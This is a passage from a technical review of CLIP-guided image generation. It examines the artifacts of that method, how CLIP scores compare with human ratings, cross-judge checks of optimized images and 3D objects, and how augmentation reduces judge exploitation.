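She tried to get around this by starting a run from a picture of two ordinary wooden dining chairs. The search gave them thick, knotted seats, backs of carved pillars and cartoonish blue paint, and badly distorted legs. They looked more like chairs than anything else in the series, but less like chairs than the two in the original picture.

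This looks like the worst case described in the introduction, in which a search starts from a good picture and moves to a worse one because the judge scores it higher. But the original chairs were not blue or spalted, so the score could have risen for a good reason, with the damage to the legs as a side effect. Shane blames the way VQGAN presents candidate chairs to CLIP, since CLIP can recognize a chair. But CLIP could recognize a chair in both pictures and still score the melted one higher for its wood. Telling these explanations apart would require the scores of the first and last pictures and of a well-formed chair in blue spalted pine.

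Shane had tried something similar with her sheep prompt in that post on AI Weirdness, starting from a picture of a green hillside with the sheep removed. The search added pale lumps that could have been sheep or cauliflower, and perhaps some palm trees, and destroyed the original composition. When she added a phrase about National Geographic photography, she got attractive cliffs and trees, but the sheep looked like people crawling under green blankets. A version in the style of Disney had dramatic lighting and sheep like bundles of colored cloth. Style words could improve the landscape a lot, but the sheep still looked wrong after several changes of wording, which makes this stronger evidence than one failed picture.

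Big Sleep had a similar problem. In AI Weirdness' *Searching for Bernie*, it was given the prompt "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers". As the search continued, the picture's texture became finer, but the animal still looked like a dog rather than a dinosaur.

Texture was also what these programs did best. In Liu and Chilton's study, ink wash painting was the most successful style, and the five best subjects were ocean, forest, house, eye and dancing. An ocean or a forest can look much the same from edge to edge, so a picture of one can be good without a clear arrangement of parts. Texture became a fault when it didn't match the style, as when a Cubist cat had photorealistic fur or a river that should have been a sketch had the surface of a real one.

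Crowson and colleagues provide some evidence that does not depend on CLIP. They generated six pictures by prompting for a painting by a named artist, then ran each through Google's reverse image search. Every time, the most similar image was a real painting by that artist. They also say the pictures often lacked cohesion, which they attribute to the vague prompt. The sample is small, but it suggests that a CLIP-guided search can get an artist's colors and brushwork right, as measured by reverse image search, while the composition remains poor.

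### Fused objects and lost relations

Liu and colleagues, who developed FuseDream, show two of Big Sleep's failures with dogs. For "a photo of a blue dog", it produced nothing clearly recognizable. For "a photo of a flaming dog", it mixed the flames and the dog in a way they call unnatural. The second example is hard to judge because nobody has a photograph of a flaming dog to compare it with, and a good picture would also have to combine the two.

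In FuseDream, the version that uses a single BigGAN picture turned the prompt "a dog near a boat" into a boat with a sail that looked like a dog. The picture merges two things that the prompt describes as separate, which a person would not accept as an interpretation of "near".

For "a butterfly near a boat", the same version of FuseDream produced a butterfly and no boat. Liu and Chilton also found missing subjects, especially with abstract words such as "progress" and with "website" in styles much older than computers. These omissions are the opposite of what one would expect if CLIP rewarded the mere presence of everything in the prompt, since a boat should then appear somewhere, even in the wrong place. Its absence suggests that BigGAN could not easily produce both things or that the search got stuck before it found them. FuseDream's two-picture version did produce both, which fits this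 explanation.

Sotala's series is the most systematic attempt by a user to see what each part of a prompt contributed. He started with "solarpunk airships fleeing a dragon" and changed one or more parts at a time. (Solarpunk is optimistic, environmentalist science fiction.) The post shows 30 of these prompts. Some add an artist or a medium, while others replace the airships with trains or the dragon with an octopus, a nuclear blast or a baby. Sotala fixed the random seed so that every run used the same random numbers. Marcello Herreshoff forgot to do this for the six pictures he contributed, but they were similar enough that Sotala did not notice.

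Sotala was not sure that any of the pictures showed "fleeing". He concluded that the system seemed better at understanding individual words than sentences. The pictures are consistent with that, but the prompts don't test it very well. Fleeing is difficult to show in a still picture, and viewers might disagree about whether airships flying away from a dragon are fleeing it. Sotala also never reversed the roles. If "a dragon fleeing solarpunk airships" had produced similar pictures from the same seed, that would have been much better evidence that word order made little difference.

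Liu and Chilton systematically varied the wording, making pictures from nine phrasings of each of 144 combinations of subject and style, such as "an abstract painting of love" and "love in the style of abstract art". For each combination, two annotators marked any pictures that were much better or worse than the rest. Liu and Chilton found no significant effect of phrasing and advise users to concentrate on keywords. But the annotators agreed on which pictures stood out hardly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.0013, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), so the study could easily have missed a real difference. And since all nine phrasings mean about the same thing, even a judge that interpreted sentences very well should lead to similar pictures.

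The images got attributes wrong as well as relations. Matching each attribute or role in a description to the right object is called binding, and putting it on the wrong object is misbinding. One of Shane's prompts asked for a dining chair of blue spalted pine, standing on a dirt path with a brick wall behind it. The picture had a chair of blue wood with golden streaks, but also a blue bottle on a blue end table and a second end table made from a stump, although only the chair was supposed to be blue or wooden. Position was also difficult to control. Frans and colleagues say it is hard to get CLIPDraw to move a sailboat to the other side of a drawing.

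### Several meanings at once

For the prompt "Fast Food", CLIPDraw drew a McDonald's logo, a set of hamburgers and two joggers in a race. A human illustrator would normally pick one meaning, unless the drawing was a joke. Frans and colleagues checked which words CLIP placed closest to the finished drawing, and found both "hamburger" and "jogging" among them. This is one of the few times anyone compared an odd picture with CLIP's own output. It shows that CLIP's embedding of the drawing reflects both meanings, so viewers didn't just imagine the joggers. It doesn't show that the joggers raised the score for "Fast Food". Testing that would require erasing them and scoring the drawing again.

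Their drawing for "a painting of a starry night sky" shows a large moon and a few stars in a painterly style, which already satisfies the prompt. It also shows a painter and a canvas covered with black and blue swirls that resemble van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. "Painting" thus appears as both a style and an object in the scene, and the starry sky appears twice.

Shane got a similar mixture from VQGAN. In another post on AI Weirdness, "a gothic wardrobe" produced a closet full of black, pleated dresses in a stone room. When she added "made of oak", she got a wooden structure with drawers and a single black dress, but parts of the wood were pleated like a garment. She finally asked for a wardrobe in the style of gothic architecture, with a positive weight on "furniture" and a negative one on "clothes", and got a wooden cabinet with many doors and confusing geometry. VQGAN could produce a recognizable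 cabinet, and the ambiguity of the first prompt probably explains much of the clothing.

Sometimes the second meaning comes from only part of a phrase. The picture of a chair in beetle kill pine included three large green-black beetles. In a post on AI Weirdness, Shane asked for a toaster made of chrome and could not get rid of the Google Chrome logo's colors, which appeared as reflections along the shiny edges. These pictures contain things that often appear with the prompt's words on the internet, whether or not they fit its meaning.

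In Liu and Chilton's study, an unintended meaning of a prompt could completely replace the intended one. Mola is a Latin American folk art, but also a kind of fish, and the pictures in "mola style" were mostly blue, with people and other subjects blended into fish. Liu and Chilton suggest that ImageNet's many animal categories contributed to this. "Action painting", which refers to dripping and splattering paint, produced pictures of a man or woman in action. "Dark academia", a gothic internet aesthetic, often produced a cartoon character with green hair, perhaps because of the anime series *My Hero Academia*. People judging these pictures would call them wrong, but the errors were partly due to ambiguous prompts, since a person who had never heard of mola art might also have drawn a fish.

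Some images had words from the prompt written in them, such as letters resembling "Yeti" in CLIPDraw's "Yeti taking a selfie" and "DADA" in a VQGAN picture of happiness in the Dadaist style.

### Evidence from selected pictures

The table sorts the examples by generator. A dash means that none of these sources describes a clear case, not that it never happened.

| Kind | BigGAN | VQGAN | Curves (CLIPDraw) |
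|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | – | Connected limbs in the High Renaissance style | Many boats for "a sailboat" |
| Fragments | Neck and spots of a giraffe | Chair with tangled legs and one arm | – |
| Texture in place of objects | Giraffe-spotted dough | Wood filling the frame | – |
| Fusion | Boat with a dog-like sail | People blended with fish | – |
| Lost relations | No giraffe taking part in the contest | Airships that may not be fleeing | Sailboat hard to move to the other side |
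| Several meanings | – | Dresses and furniture for "wardrobe" | Hamburgers and joggers for "Fast Food" |

Each kind of fault occurs with at least two generators, which suggests that CLIP or another shared part of the loop causes it. But two generators could also produce similar faults for different reasons, neither involving CLIP. VQGAN may break up a chair because its codes describe small patches, while BigGAN may break up a giraffe because it never learned a giraffe category.

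A handful of selected examples can show that an artifact occurs but not how often, because the people who published these pictures had different reasons for choosing them. Liu and colleagues wanted to demonstrate an improvement over Big Sleep, so they had a reason to show its failures. For their own method, they printed 36 pictures of a colorful robot on an iced lake, chosen from 50 by AugCLIP score, and in other cases the best three of five. They therefore used the same judge to guide the search and to choose which pictures readers would see. A picture that scored well for a bad reason was more likely to be printed than one that CLIP scored too low.

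Users often chose pictures because they were strange. ML Berkeley says the weirdness of the CLIP-based works is what makes them artistic and beautiful. Shane noticed that the blue veins in one of her wooden pictures were far more extreme than in real pine, but kept them because she found them gorgeous. Someone who wanted a faithful picture of a chair would have considered them a defect. Sotala called the first pictures in his post his "choice picks".

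The users also influenced one another, so their reports are not fully independent. Sotala and Shane both refer to the Twitter account @images_ai, which posted such pictures and took requests. Herreshoff, who contributed to Sotala's series, was also the reader who told Shane about negative weights. If several people used similar code and borrowed each other's prompts, a shared setting could produce the same artifact in all their posts.

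Liu and Chilton avoided some of these problems by fixing the subjects and styles in advance, but their ratings can't replace a count of artifacts. In their test of 51 styles, they told annotators to rate only how well a picture represented the style, so a picture with a malformed subject could still get full marks. A later test of 51 subjects in 31 styles combined subject and style in one rating, so a low rating doesn't show which one failed. They had also run a pilot with subjects alone, but abandoned it because the pictures were too consistently poor to evaluate. The remaining prompts therefore suited the method, and their standard form, "SUBJECT in the style of STYLE", never specified a relation between two objects.

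They did show that one picture is weak evidence of how well a prompt works. For each of the 144 combinations, they made nine pictures that differed only in the random seed, and annotators found significantly more outliers in quality than expected if the seed made no difference. Agreement between the annotators was again low, with a kappa of 0.13, though better than in the test of phrasings. Sotala's impression that Herreshoff's pictures matched his own is consistent with this, since pictures can share a subject and a general look but still differ greatly in quality. Most of the prompts in the table have only one published picture, and another seed might have given Shane a better chair or Frans and colleagues a single sailboat.

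## CLIP scores compared with human judgments

To measure how far CLIP departs from human judgment, we need a CLIP score and a human rating for the same picture. Two of the best-documented tests of VQGAN with CLIP each provide only one of the two. Roboflow published a CLIP score far above those of human drawings, while Crowson and colleagues published excellent human ratings. The two results seem at first to conflict.

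### The paint.wtf comparison

Roboflow ran paint.wtf, an online game in which the language model GPT wrote prompts, people drew pictures for them, and CLIP scored the drawings. In July 2021, Roboflow co-founder Brad Dwyer used VQGAN with CLIP to make pictures for the prompt "raccoon driving a tractor". More than 3,000 people had already drawn that scene, so he could compare their scores with the generated picture's.

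| Picture | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Best drawing for each of 21 prompts, on average | 0.370 |
| Best drawing of a raccoon driving a tractor | 0.425 |
| Best drawing without writing, any prompt (an elephant on a house) | 0.441 |
| Best drawing, any prompt (a Utah hunting license, with writing) | 0.460 |
| Generated picture of a raccoon driving a tractor | 0.564 |

The generated picture scored 0.139 higher than the best drawing of the raccoon, which is a very large difference for CLIP. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's training allowed, the generated picture would get about a million times the drawing's weight.

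Dwyer also scored a sample of one million photographs from the website Unsplash against their captions, and none scored as high as the people's drawings or the generated picture. But a caption may mention little of what a photograph shows. When Dwyer tried to write the highest-scoring caption he could for one ordinary photograph, he reached 0.4565 by listing its contents, including the words on a jacket and two pugs in the background.

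Each drawing in the table had the highest CLIP score of at least 1,000 drawings for its prompt, so CLIP had already selected these drawings. Some players also found that writing words in their drawings raised the score. Roboflow penalized the hunting license drawing on its leaderboard for "cheating" with text, although real hunting licenses also have text.

The generated picture's higher score of 0.564 could come from a better match to the prompt, a larger error by CLIP, or both. People drew with simple tools, so VQGAN's raccoon on a tractor may have fit the prompt better than their drawings. Dwyer set out to ask whether the pictures CLIP scored highest would also be the ones he thought best, but his post on the company's blog gives no ratings. It also gives the score of only one generated picture, his highest-scoring raccoon after trying various prompts and starting images, so a typical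 run may have scored lower.

### Human ratings of VQGAN-CLIP

For the ratings mentioned in the introduction, Crowson and colleagues had raters score pictures from 1 to 5 and told them to score a picture that matched the prompt higher than a better-looking one that did not. A rater following this instruction could give full marks to a picture with melted shapes or a duplicated subject, as long as it showed what the prompt described.

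VQGAN-CLIP received an average rating of 4.6, compared with 2.7 for minDALL-E, a small public model built on the same approach as DALL-E. GLIDE, a text-to-image model from OpenAI, averaged 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate judge. However, GLIDE's developers had found in their own comparison that people preferred classifier-free guidance.

The paper doesn't state how many people rated each picture, but each picture probably received six ratings. All 48 average ratings (four systems on twelve prompts) end in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8, the only digits that appear when sixths are rounded to one decimal place. If the last digits were random, the chance of this pattern would be far below one in a billion. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reviews papers in the field and finds that most leave out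 the number of annotators per sample.

Six ratings per picture is a small sample, but VQGAN-CLIP came first on eleven of the twelve prompts, often by more than a point. More raters would probably not have changed the ranking, and their number matters less than the choice of prompts and competing methods.

The competing models had the advantage of best-of-five selection, but Crowson and colleagues had no access to the full DALL-E and GLIDE, which had 12 billion and 5 billion parameters. They used public substitutes with between 0.8 and 1.3 billion. VQGAN-CLIP had only 227 million, so size does not explain its higher ratings. The ratings show that VQGAN-CLIP beat the models the public could use in early 2022, but they do not show how it would have done against the best ones.

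The prompts suited a method that is good at style and texture. Most of the twelve that Crowson and colleagues print name one subject and a style, and none specifies an exact number of objects or gives two objects different colors. One describes a candy dish of "glass candies, mints, and other assorted sweets", but a jumble of repeated sweets would depict that correctly. Crowson and colleagues say they chose the prompts without knowing how the models would handle them. However, the same twelve appear in a figure and, according to its caption, were selected to demonstrate the range of styles VQGAN-CLIP can produce.

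If the letters in the table of ratings follow the order in which the prompts are printed, VQGAN-CLIP got a perfect 5.0 for both a colored pencil drawing of a waterfall and a building in a serene landscape. Its lowest rating was 3.8, for "effervescent hope", and the candy dish got 4.3, the third lowest.

### Why the two results can both be right

A picture can have both a very high CLIP score and a very good rating, but the rating reaches its maximum first. Once every rater has given a picture a 5, further optimization can't raise its average rating. It can still raise the CLIP score, because the cosine is far below its maximum of 1. Continuing the search after the rating reaches its maximum therefore widens the gap between score and rating even if the picture stays just as good.

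People can judge that a picture matches its caption even when its CLIP score is low. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, asked people whether captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, accurately described pictures made by Google's Imagen. Counting "yes" as 100 and "somewhat" as 50, Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the original photographs 91.9. The versions of Imagen plotted in the paper have CLIP scores below about 0.3 on COCO captions. These scores can't be compared directly with 0.564, because the prompts differ from Dwyer's and the version of CLIP may differ too. But they suggest that a picture can match its text about as well as a photograph does while scoring well below 0.564.

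The prompts also differ in difficulty, which is another reason for the apparent conflict. A raccoon driving a tractor requires two things in a particular relation, while a waterfall in colored pencil does not. Crowson and colleagues' ratings would be compatible with a serious weakness on prompts like the raccoon one. They say that a detailed analysis of how their method combines several concepts is outside the paper's scope.

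Saharia and colleagues tested VQGAN with CLIP on DrawBench, their benchmark of 200 harder prompts in eleven categories, including colors, counting and positions. Two of the prompts are "A black apple and a green backpack" and "A horse riding an astronaut". Raters, 25 for each category, saw eight randomly generated pictures from each of two systems and chose the set that better represented the prompt. They strongly preferred Imagen to VQGAN with CLIP, for both its match with the text and the quality of its pictures.

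DrawBench is a fairer test than the twelve prompts in one respect, because neither its prompts nor its samples favored VQGAN. But Imagen was a much larger system trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and raters also preferred it to GLIDE and DALL-E 2. Saharia and colleagues report only a total over all categories for VQGAN with CLIP. VQGAN with CLIP could have lost as badly on plain subjects as on colors and positions, so the total doesn't show how much of the loss came from misbinding.

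Liu and Chilton found lower ratings even for simple prompts. Two annotators rated 1,581 VQGAN pictures of a subject in a given style, and the averages ranged from 3.05 out of 5 for abstract subjects in abstract styles to 3.54 for concrete subjects in figurative styles. Many of Crowson and colleagues' prompts had about the same form, but they reported 4.6. The scales differ, since Liu and Chilton's covered style as well as subject, and their set included awkward combinations of the two. The difference of more than a point suggests that the 4.6 reflects favorable prompts rather than the method's general performance.

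### Human preferences during a run

Another experiment by Liu and Chilton came closest to comparing score and preference on the same CLIP-guided pictures. They ran VQGAN with CLIP for 1,000 steps on each of 72 combinations of subject and style, saving a picture every 100 steps. Annotators saw the ten pictures from each run side by side and chose the one they liked best. Liu and Chilton state that the last step had the lowest loss, so annotators would mostly have chosen late pictures if their preferences had followed the score.

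The annotators most often chose the pictures from steps 200, 100 and 500, and the median choice was step 400. The choices differed significantly from an even spread (p = 0.01), and agreement between annotators was fair (kappa = 0.33). The preference for early pictures was moderate. Given the median, at least half of the choices fell at step 400 or earlier, compared with the 40 percent expected from random choices.

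Liu and Chilton suggest that people preferred the early pictures for their softer look, because contrast became exaggerated later. If so, the later pictures may have matched their prompts just as well, since a harsh picture of a cat can match "cat" as well as a soft one. The experiment shows that a better score did not make pictures more pleasing. Testing whether the later pictures also matched their prompts less well would have required annotators to rate the match at each step.

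Dwyer's observations of his own runs fit this pattern. He found that a picture's composition was fixed after about 100 steps, and that a run that looked unpromising by then was not worth continuing. After about 2,000 steps, details still changed but the picture hardly improved. If the composition settles this early, much of the later increase in score must come from changes to details, color and texture.

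### CLIP scores for other generated pictures

CLIP's scores agree fairly well with human judgments of images that were not optimized to raise those scores. In *GenEval* (2023), which tests whether generated images contain the right objects, CLIP agreed with human annotators 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent agreement between two annotators. *GenEval* used a later and larger version of CLIP, chosen because it agreed with people best. The agreement is weaker for prompts about how several things combine. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports rank correlations between CLIP scores and human ratings of 0.22 to 0.54 across eight categories, where 1 means identical rankings. CLIP was not among the best metrics in any category.

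A modest amount of selection by CLIP score among finished pictures can improve the results by human standards. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) used several metrics to choose one of Stable Diffusion's candidate pictures for each DrawBench prompt. The average human-labeled score was 66.7 for pictures chosen at random, 77.4 for those chosen by CLIP score, and 87.1 for those chosen by a metric based on questions about the picture.

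Some generators produce pictures that get higher CLIP scores than real photographs without a separate search for each picture. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* also compares CLIP scores with human ratings on COCO captions. Pictures from Stable Diffusion and from LAFITE, a generator trained using CLIP, scored higher than the real photographs, but people rated the photographs as the best match for the captions.

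CLIP had helped to make both kinds of picture. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) attributes a similar advantage of Stable Diffusion over real photographs to its use of CLIP as a text encoder. This is plausible, but Stable Diffusion's pictures may also show typical features of a caption's subject more prominently than photographs do. In *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022), a study of picture editing, the real reference pictures scored higher than those from all four generators on a CLIP-based retrieval test. Generated pictures therefore don't always outscore real ones, so we wouldn't expect Dwyer's result from just any computer-generated picture.

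### Checking the score with another judge

Even without human ratings, researchers can test whether a search exploited its judge if they score the resulting picture with a model the search did not use. If the picture's score rose only because the search exploited errors peculiar to the first judge, the second model's score should rise less.

Researchers who used CLIP to make three-dimensional objects ran such tests in 2021 and 2022. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021) describes a search that adjusts a small network representing an object's color and density at every point in space. The program renders the object from random directions and changes the network to raise the renderings' CLIP scores. The search works like the loop for flat pictures, with a renderer as the generator.

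The researchers evaluated the objects with CLIP R-Precision, the percentage of pictures for which a model such as CLIP picks the right caption from a list. They made objects for 153 COCO captions and rendered them from a higher camera angle than the search had used. They repeated the experiment with two versions of CLIP and with LiT, a similar model trained on a different, larger set of captioned pictures. Bold entries in the table are cases where the same model guided the search and judged the result.

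| Picture | Judged by CLIP ViT-B/32 | Judged by CLIP ViT-B/16 | Judged by LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| Objects optimized with ViT-B/32 | **86.6** | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| Objects optimized with ViT-B/16 | 59.8 | **93.5** | 35.6 |
| Objects optimized with LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | **88.9** |

Each model scored the objects optimized against it higher than real photographs, while every other model scored those objects lower than the photographs. Objects optimized against ViT-B/16 scored 14 points higher than the photographs with that model, but 17 points lower with ViT-B/32 and 40 points lower with LiT. Much of the apparent success was therefore specific to the model that guided the search. The advantage with that model persisted at the new camera angle, so the search had done more than fit a few particular renderings.

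LiT still matched more than a third of the ViT-B/16 objects to the right caption, so the objects were not meaningless. Objects optimized with either version of CLIP did better when judged by the other version than by LiT, perhaps because the two versions were trained on the same pictures and shared some errors. LiT is also designed for sharper pictures than CLIP is, and the renderings were small, which may have further lowered its ratings of the CLIP objects.

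*CLIP-Mesh* (2022) found the same pattern with objects made of textured surfaces. Objects optimized with ViT-B/16 scored 96.7 percent when evaluated with that model but 67.8 percent with ViT-B/32. Those optimized with ViT-B/32 scored 91.4 percent with that model but 75.8 percent with ViT-B/16.

Scoring with a different version of CLIP does not always reveal the problem. *TextMesh* (2023) tested CLIP-Mesh on 35 prompts, mostly for single objects, and three versions of CLIP picked the right caption 99 to 100 percent of the time. Two newer methods that did not optimize against CLIP got 91 to 97 percent. With so few and such simple prompts, an object needs only a few distinctive features for CLIP to match it to its caption. *TextMesh* also warns that the metric does not measure whether an object looks realistic or consistent from all sides.

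*DreamFusion* (2022), which introduced one of the newer methods, says that Dream Fields and CLIP-Mesh have an "unfair advantage" because they use CLIP in both search and evaluation. DreamFusion still beat both on colored renderings. The paper also tested the shapes alone, without color or texture. CLIP matched DreamFusion's shapes to their captions 58.5 percent of the time, but did little better than chance with the paper's own version of Dream Fields. CLIP had apparently been matching Dream Fields objects to their captions mostly by their surfaces, much as wood grain stood in for a chair in Shane's pictures. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because DreamFusion had used uncolored renderings during its search and Dream Fields had not.

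## Experiments that changed one part of the pipeline

The pictures that users posted usually differ in several ways at once. Some developers made tighter comparisons by keeping CLIP and the prompt the same and changing the generator, the augmentation or the starting point. Most of these experiments consist of a few printed pictures, but two also include scores.

### Changing the generator

In June 2021, Frans and colleagues compared CLIPDraw's curves with raw pixels, BigGAN, and curves without augmentation. They ran each method for 250 steps on the same prompts and showed the results only in a figure. For the 2022 NeurIPS version, they added VQGAN and a table of scores. They ran each method on seven prompts, with ten random seeds per prompt, and averaged the cosine similarity between the prompt and 64 randomly distorted copies of each picture.

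| Prompt | Curves | VQGAN | BigGAN | Curves without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drawing of a cat | 0.376 | 0.377 | 0.325 | 0.240 |
| A painting of a sunset | 0.390 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.325 |
| Underwater | 0.413 | 0.358 | 0.327 | 0.247 |
| Sheep wearing a top hat | 0.434 | 0.411 | 0.321 | 0.215 |
| A 3D rendering of a temple | 0.467 | 0.430 | 0.311 | 0.240 |
| Watercolor of a firetruck | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.318 | 0.233 |
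| Third Eye | 0.436 | 0.368 | 0.323 | 0.251 |

Raw pixels are omitted here because their published column has the same entry, 0.385 ± 0.009, for five of the seven prompts. Separate runs on a cat, a temple and a firetruck are very unlikely to agree that closely, so the column probably contains a copying error. The result for pixels is still based on the figure.

The comparison between CLIPDraw and its pixel version is the cleanest test of the generator, because the two programs matched in everything else, including the augmentation. The pixel pictures had interesting textures, but their colors and shapes did not form a composition. CLIP's gradient was enough to arrange curves into a recognizable drawing but not, in 250 steps, to arrange 150,528 separate color values. This doesn't show that composition has no effect on CLIP's scores, because the pixel search may have needed more steps or a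 better way of adjusting the pixels. Direct Ascent Synthesis, a later method, gets recognizable images from CLIP without a trained generator.

The comparison with BigGAN and VQGAN is less controlled, because Frans and colleagues made those pictures with Murdock's and Crowson's methods, which differ from CLIPDraw in more than the generator. The scores may also favor CLIPDraw's curves, since CLIPDraw optimized its drawings on distorted copies, probably of the same kind as those in the test.

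Frans and colleagues observe that the curves often produced several instances of a thing, while BigGAN and VQGAN tended to produce a single object. CLIP was the judge in every case, so CLIP alone does not determine whether a picture repeats its subject. They attribute the single objects to the natural images the two generators were trained on. The tendency has exceptions, such as the connected limbs in VQGAN's High Renaissance pictures.

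Other restrictions on the generator also produced coherent shapes without any training on photographs. When Frans and colleagues limited CLIPDraw to 16 strokes, it drew the Eiffel Tower as a few straight lines. More strokes added three-dimensional structure, then background colors and lighting. *CLIP-CLOP* (Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues, 2022) replaced the strokes with cut-out pictures that the search could move, rotate, stretch and recolor. It made bulls out of tree leaves and faces out of fruit. A leaf doesn't look like any part of a bull, so the bull has to come from the arrangement, which was guided only by CLIP's score and any adjustments the artist made by hand. These are selected examples, but they count against the idea that CLIP responds only to texture. The search can raise the score through shape when the generator offers few ways to raise it through texture.

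The same contrast appears in the 3D objects that Lee and Chang (2022) generated with CLIP in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*. One program stored a separate color and density for every point of a grid, which they compare to adjusting an image's pixels directly. The other computed these values with small neural networks, so changing one weight affected many points. The networks improved the objects' geometry and made them more coherent.

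The starting point of the search can matter as much as the generator. FuseDream normally starts from BigGAN's learned category vectors. Liu and colleagues also tried starting from random numbers instead, for four prompts that included "a church near forest under moonlight" and "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". All four pictures were still noise after optimization. The judge and the generator were the same in both cases, so the failure came from the search.

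### Removing the augmentation

One version of CLIPDraw omits augmentation but is otherwise identical. According to Frans and colleagues, its drawings scored high during the search but looked like nonsense to people. On the 64 distorted copies, their scores averaged 0.25 across the seven prompts, compared with 0.43 with augmentation. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.015, far less than the difference on any prompt. The difference was smallest for the sunset, perhaps because broad bands of color are easy to produce and survive most distortions.

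The paper's table doesn't include the scores of the undistorted drawings, which would show how far the scores fell, or those of the initial random curves, which would show whether the search had achieved any lasting match. Still, this is the best-controlled evidence that a search can raise CLIP's score without making a picture that people recognize.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in two case studies. In one, they attacked CLIP with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every color value by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

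$$x_i'=x_i+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right),\qquad S(x')\approx S(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The experiment started from an ordinary photograph and produced one that looked almost identical but had a much higher CLIP score. This is possible because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and the tiny gains from changing each one in the direction that raises the score add up. If color values run from 0 to 1 and each changes by 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file, the score rises by 0.1 when its slope with respect to each value averages only about 0.00017 in size. This is a rough calculation that treats the slopes as constant over the change.

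The CLIP score can also rise without the picture matching the text when the search is over BigGAN's inputs, which can't set pixels one by one. In their other case study, Liu and colleagues started from a BigGAN picture of a dog and raised the CLIP score for "a photo of a cat". BigGAN, acting as the image prior, kept the picture looking natural, but the dog remained a dog and only its color changed slightly.

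They repeated both experiments with AugCLIP, the average CLIP score over randomly distorted copies. The attack on the photograph no longer worked, and the dog quickly turned into a white cat. The introduction divided CLIP's score *S* into the real match *M* and the judge's error *e*. With the same division, the augmented score is

$$S_{\text{aug}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[S(x')]=\mathbb{E}[M(x')]+\mathbb{E}[e(x')]$$

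A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a shift or a change of tint, so the average match stays close to *M*(*x*). A pattern that depends on exact pixel values loses most of its effect when the picture shifts, so the average error can be much smaller than *e*(*x*).

Liu and colleagues also found an asymmetry in the dog experiment. Optimizing the augmented score raised the plain score about as much as optimizing the plain score directly, but optimizing the plain score didn't raise the augmented score by a similar amount. This is expected, because if most distorted copies of a picture score high, the original probably does too, but a high score for the original doesn't guarantee high scores for the copies. The gap between the two scores is therefore an easy test for this kind of judge exploitation, and it doesn't need a second judge. However, the only published evidence for the asymmetry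 is this single dog example.

In a larger test, Liu and colleagues compared FuseDream with Big Sleep, which uses the same generator. Using 30,000 COCO captions, they measured how often a model picked a picture's true caption from among 100, once with CLIP and once with an older retrieval model that was not used in the search.

| Pictures | Right caption according to CLIP (%) | Right caption according to the older model (%) |
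|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8 | 68.6 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9 | 28.8 |
| FuseDream, mixing 5 inputs | 96.4 | 65.6 |
| FuseDream, mixing 10 inputs | 98.5 | 66.1 |

CLIP scored Big Sleep's pictures higher than photographs, and FuseDream's only slightly higher than Big Sleep's. The older model scored FuseDream's pictures far higher than Big Sleep's and almost as high as photographs. FuseDream's changes therefore improved the pictures by another model's measure as well as CLIP's. Augmentation can't explain all of the improvement, because Big Sleep already averaged over random crops, and FuseDream also changed the starting point and the way it mixed BigGAN's inputs. The last two rows suggest that the benefit was shrinking. Going from five inputs to ten added two points to the CLIP score and half a point to the older model's, which is less than the variation between repeated measurements.

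Another way to guard against errors peculiar to one judge is to use several. Lee and Chang added the score of a second CLIP model to the objective and found that this could prevent adversarial results with larger models and made objects sharper. They also report that Dream Fields owed much of its quality to using LiT as the judge, and produced far worse results with ordinary CLIP models. *CLIPAG* (2024) reports experiments that changed only the judge in CLIPDraw and similar programs, replacing it with a retrained version of CLIP.

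### Different distortions and the latent penalty

Crowson and colleagues show VQGAN-CLIP images made without augmentation, with one kind of distortion, and with all kinds together. They report that affine distortions, which can shift, rotate, stretch and slant a copy of the image, reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates. Perspective changes made three-dimensional shapes more consistent, and noise helped separate the foreground from the background. They don't count duplicates or explain why the affine distortions reduced them.

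A mixture of distortions also worked best in two other studies. In FuseDream, Liu and colleagues tested color changes, shifts, resizing and erased pieces. Each affected the picture differently, and using all four produced the best-looking pictures. Lee and Chang found much the same with 3D objects. They combined color changes, shifts and erased pieces with changes of perspective and random backgrounds such as checkerboards.

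Lee and Chang's experiment shows that augmentation can fail on its own. Without augmentation or a penalty that encouraged a compact, centered object, the program produced formless floating clouds. With augmentation alone, it produced an empty scene. With the penalty, it produced a more concentrated object, which didn't vanish even with all the augmentations on. Lee and Chang suggest that augmentation makes the score change more abruptly, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to change an empty scene. Liu and colleagues argue the opposite, that averaging over distorted copies makes the score change more smoothly. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because the near-zero gradients that Lee and Chang measured would fit a flat region as well as an abrupt one.

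Frans and colleagues, by contrast, tried different augmentations in CLIPDraw and noticed no difference. Perhaps CLIPDraw's curves already rule out much of what the augmentations would otherwise have to prevent. If so, the choice of augmentations would matter more for generators that can produce fine texture.

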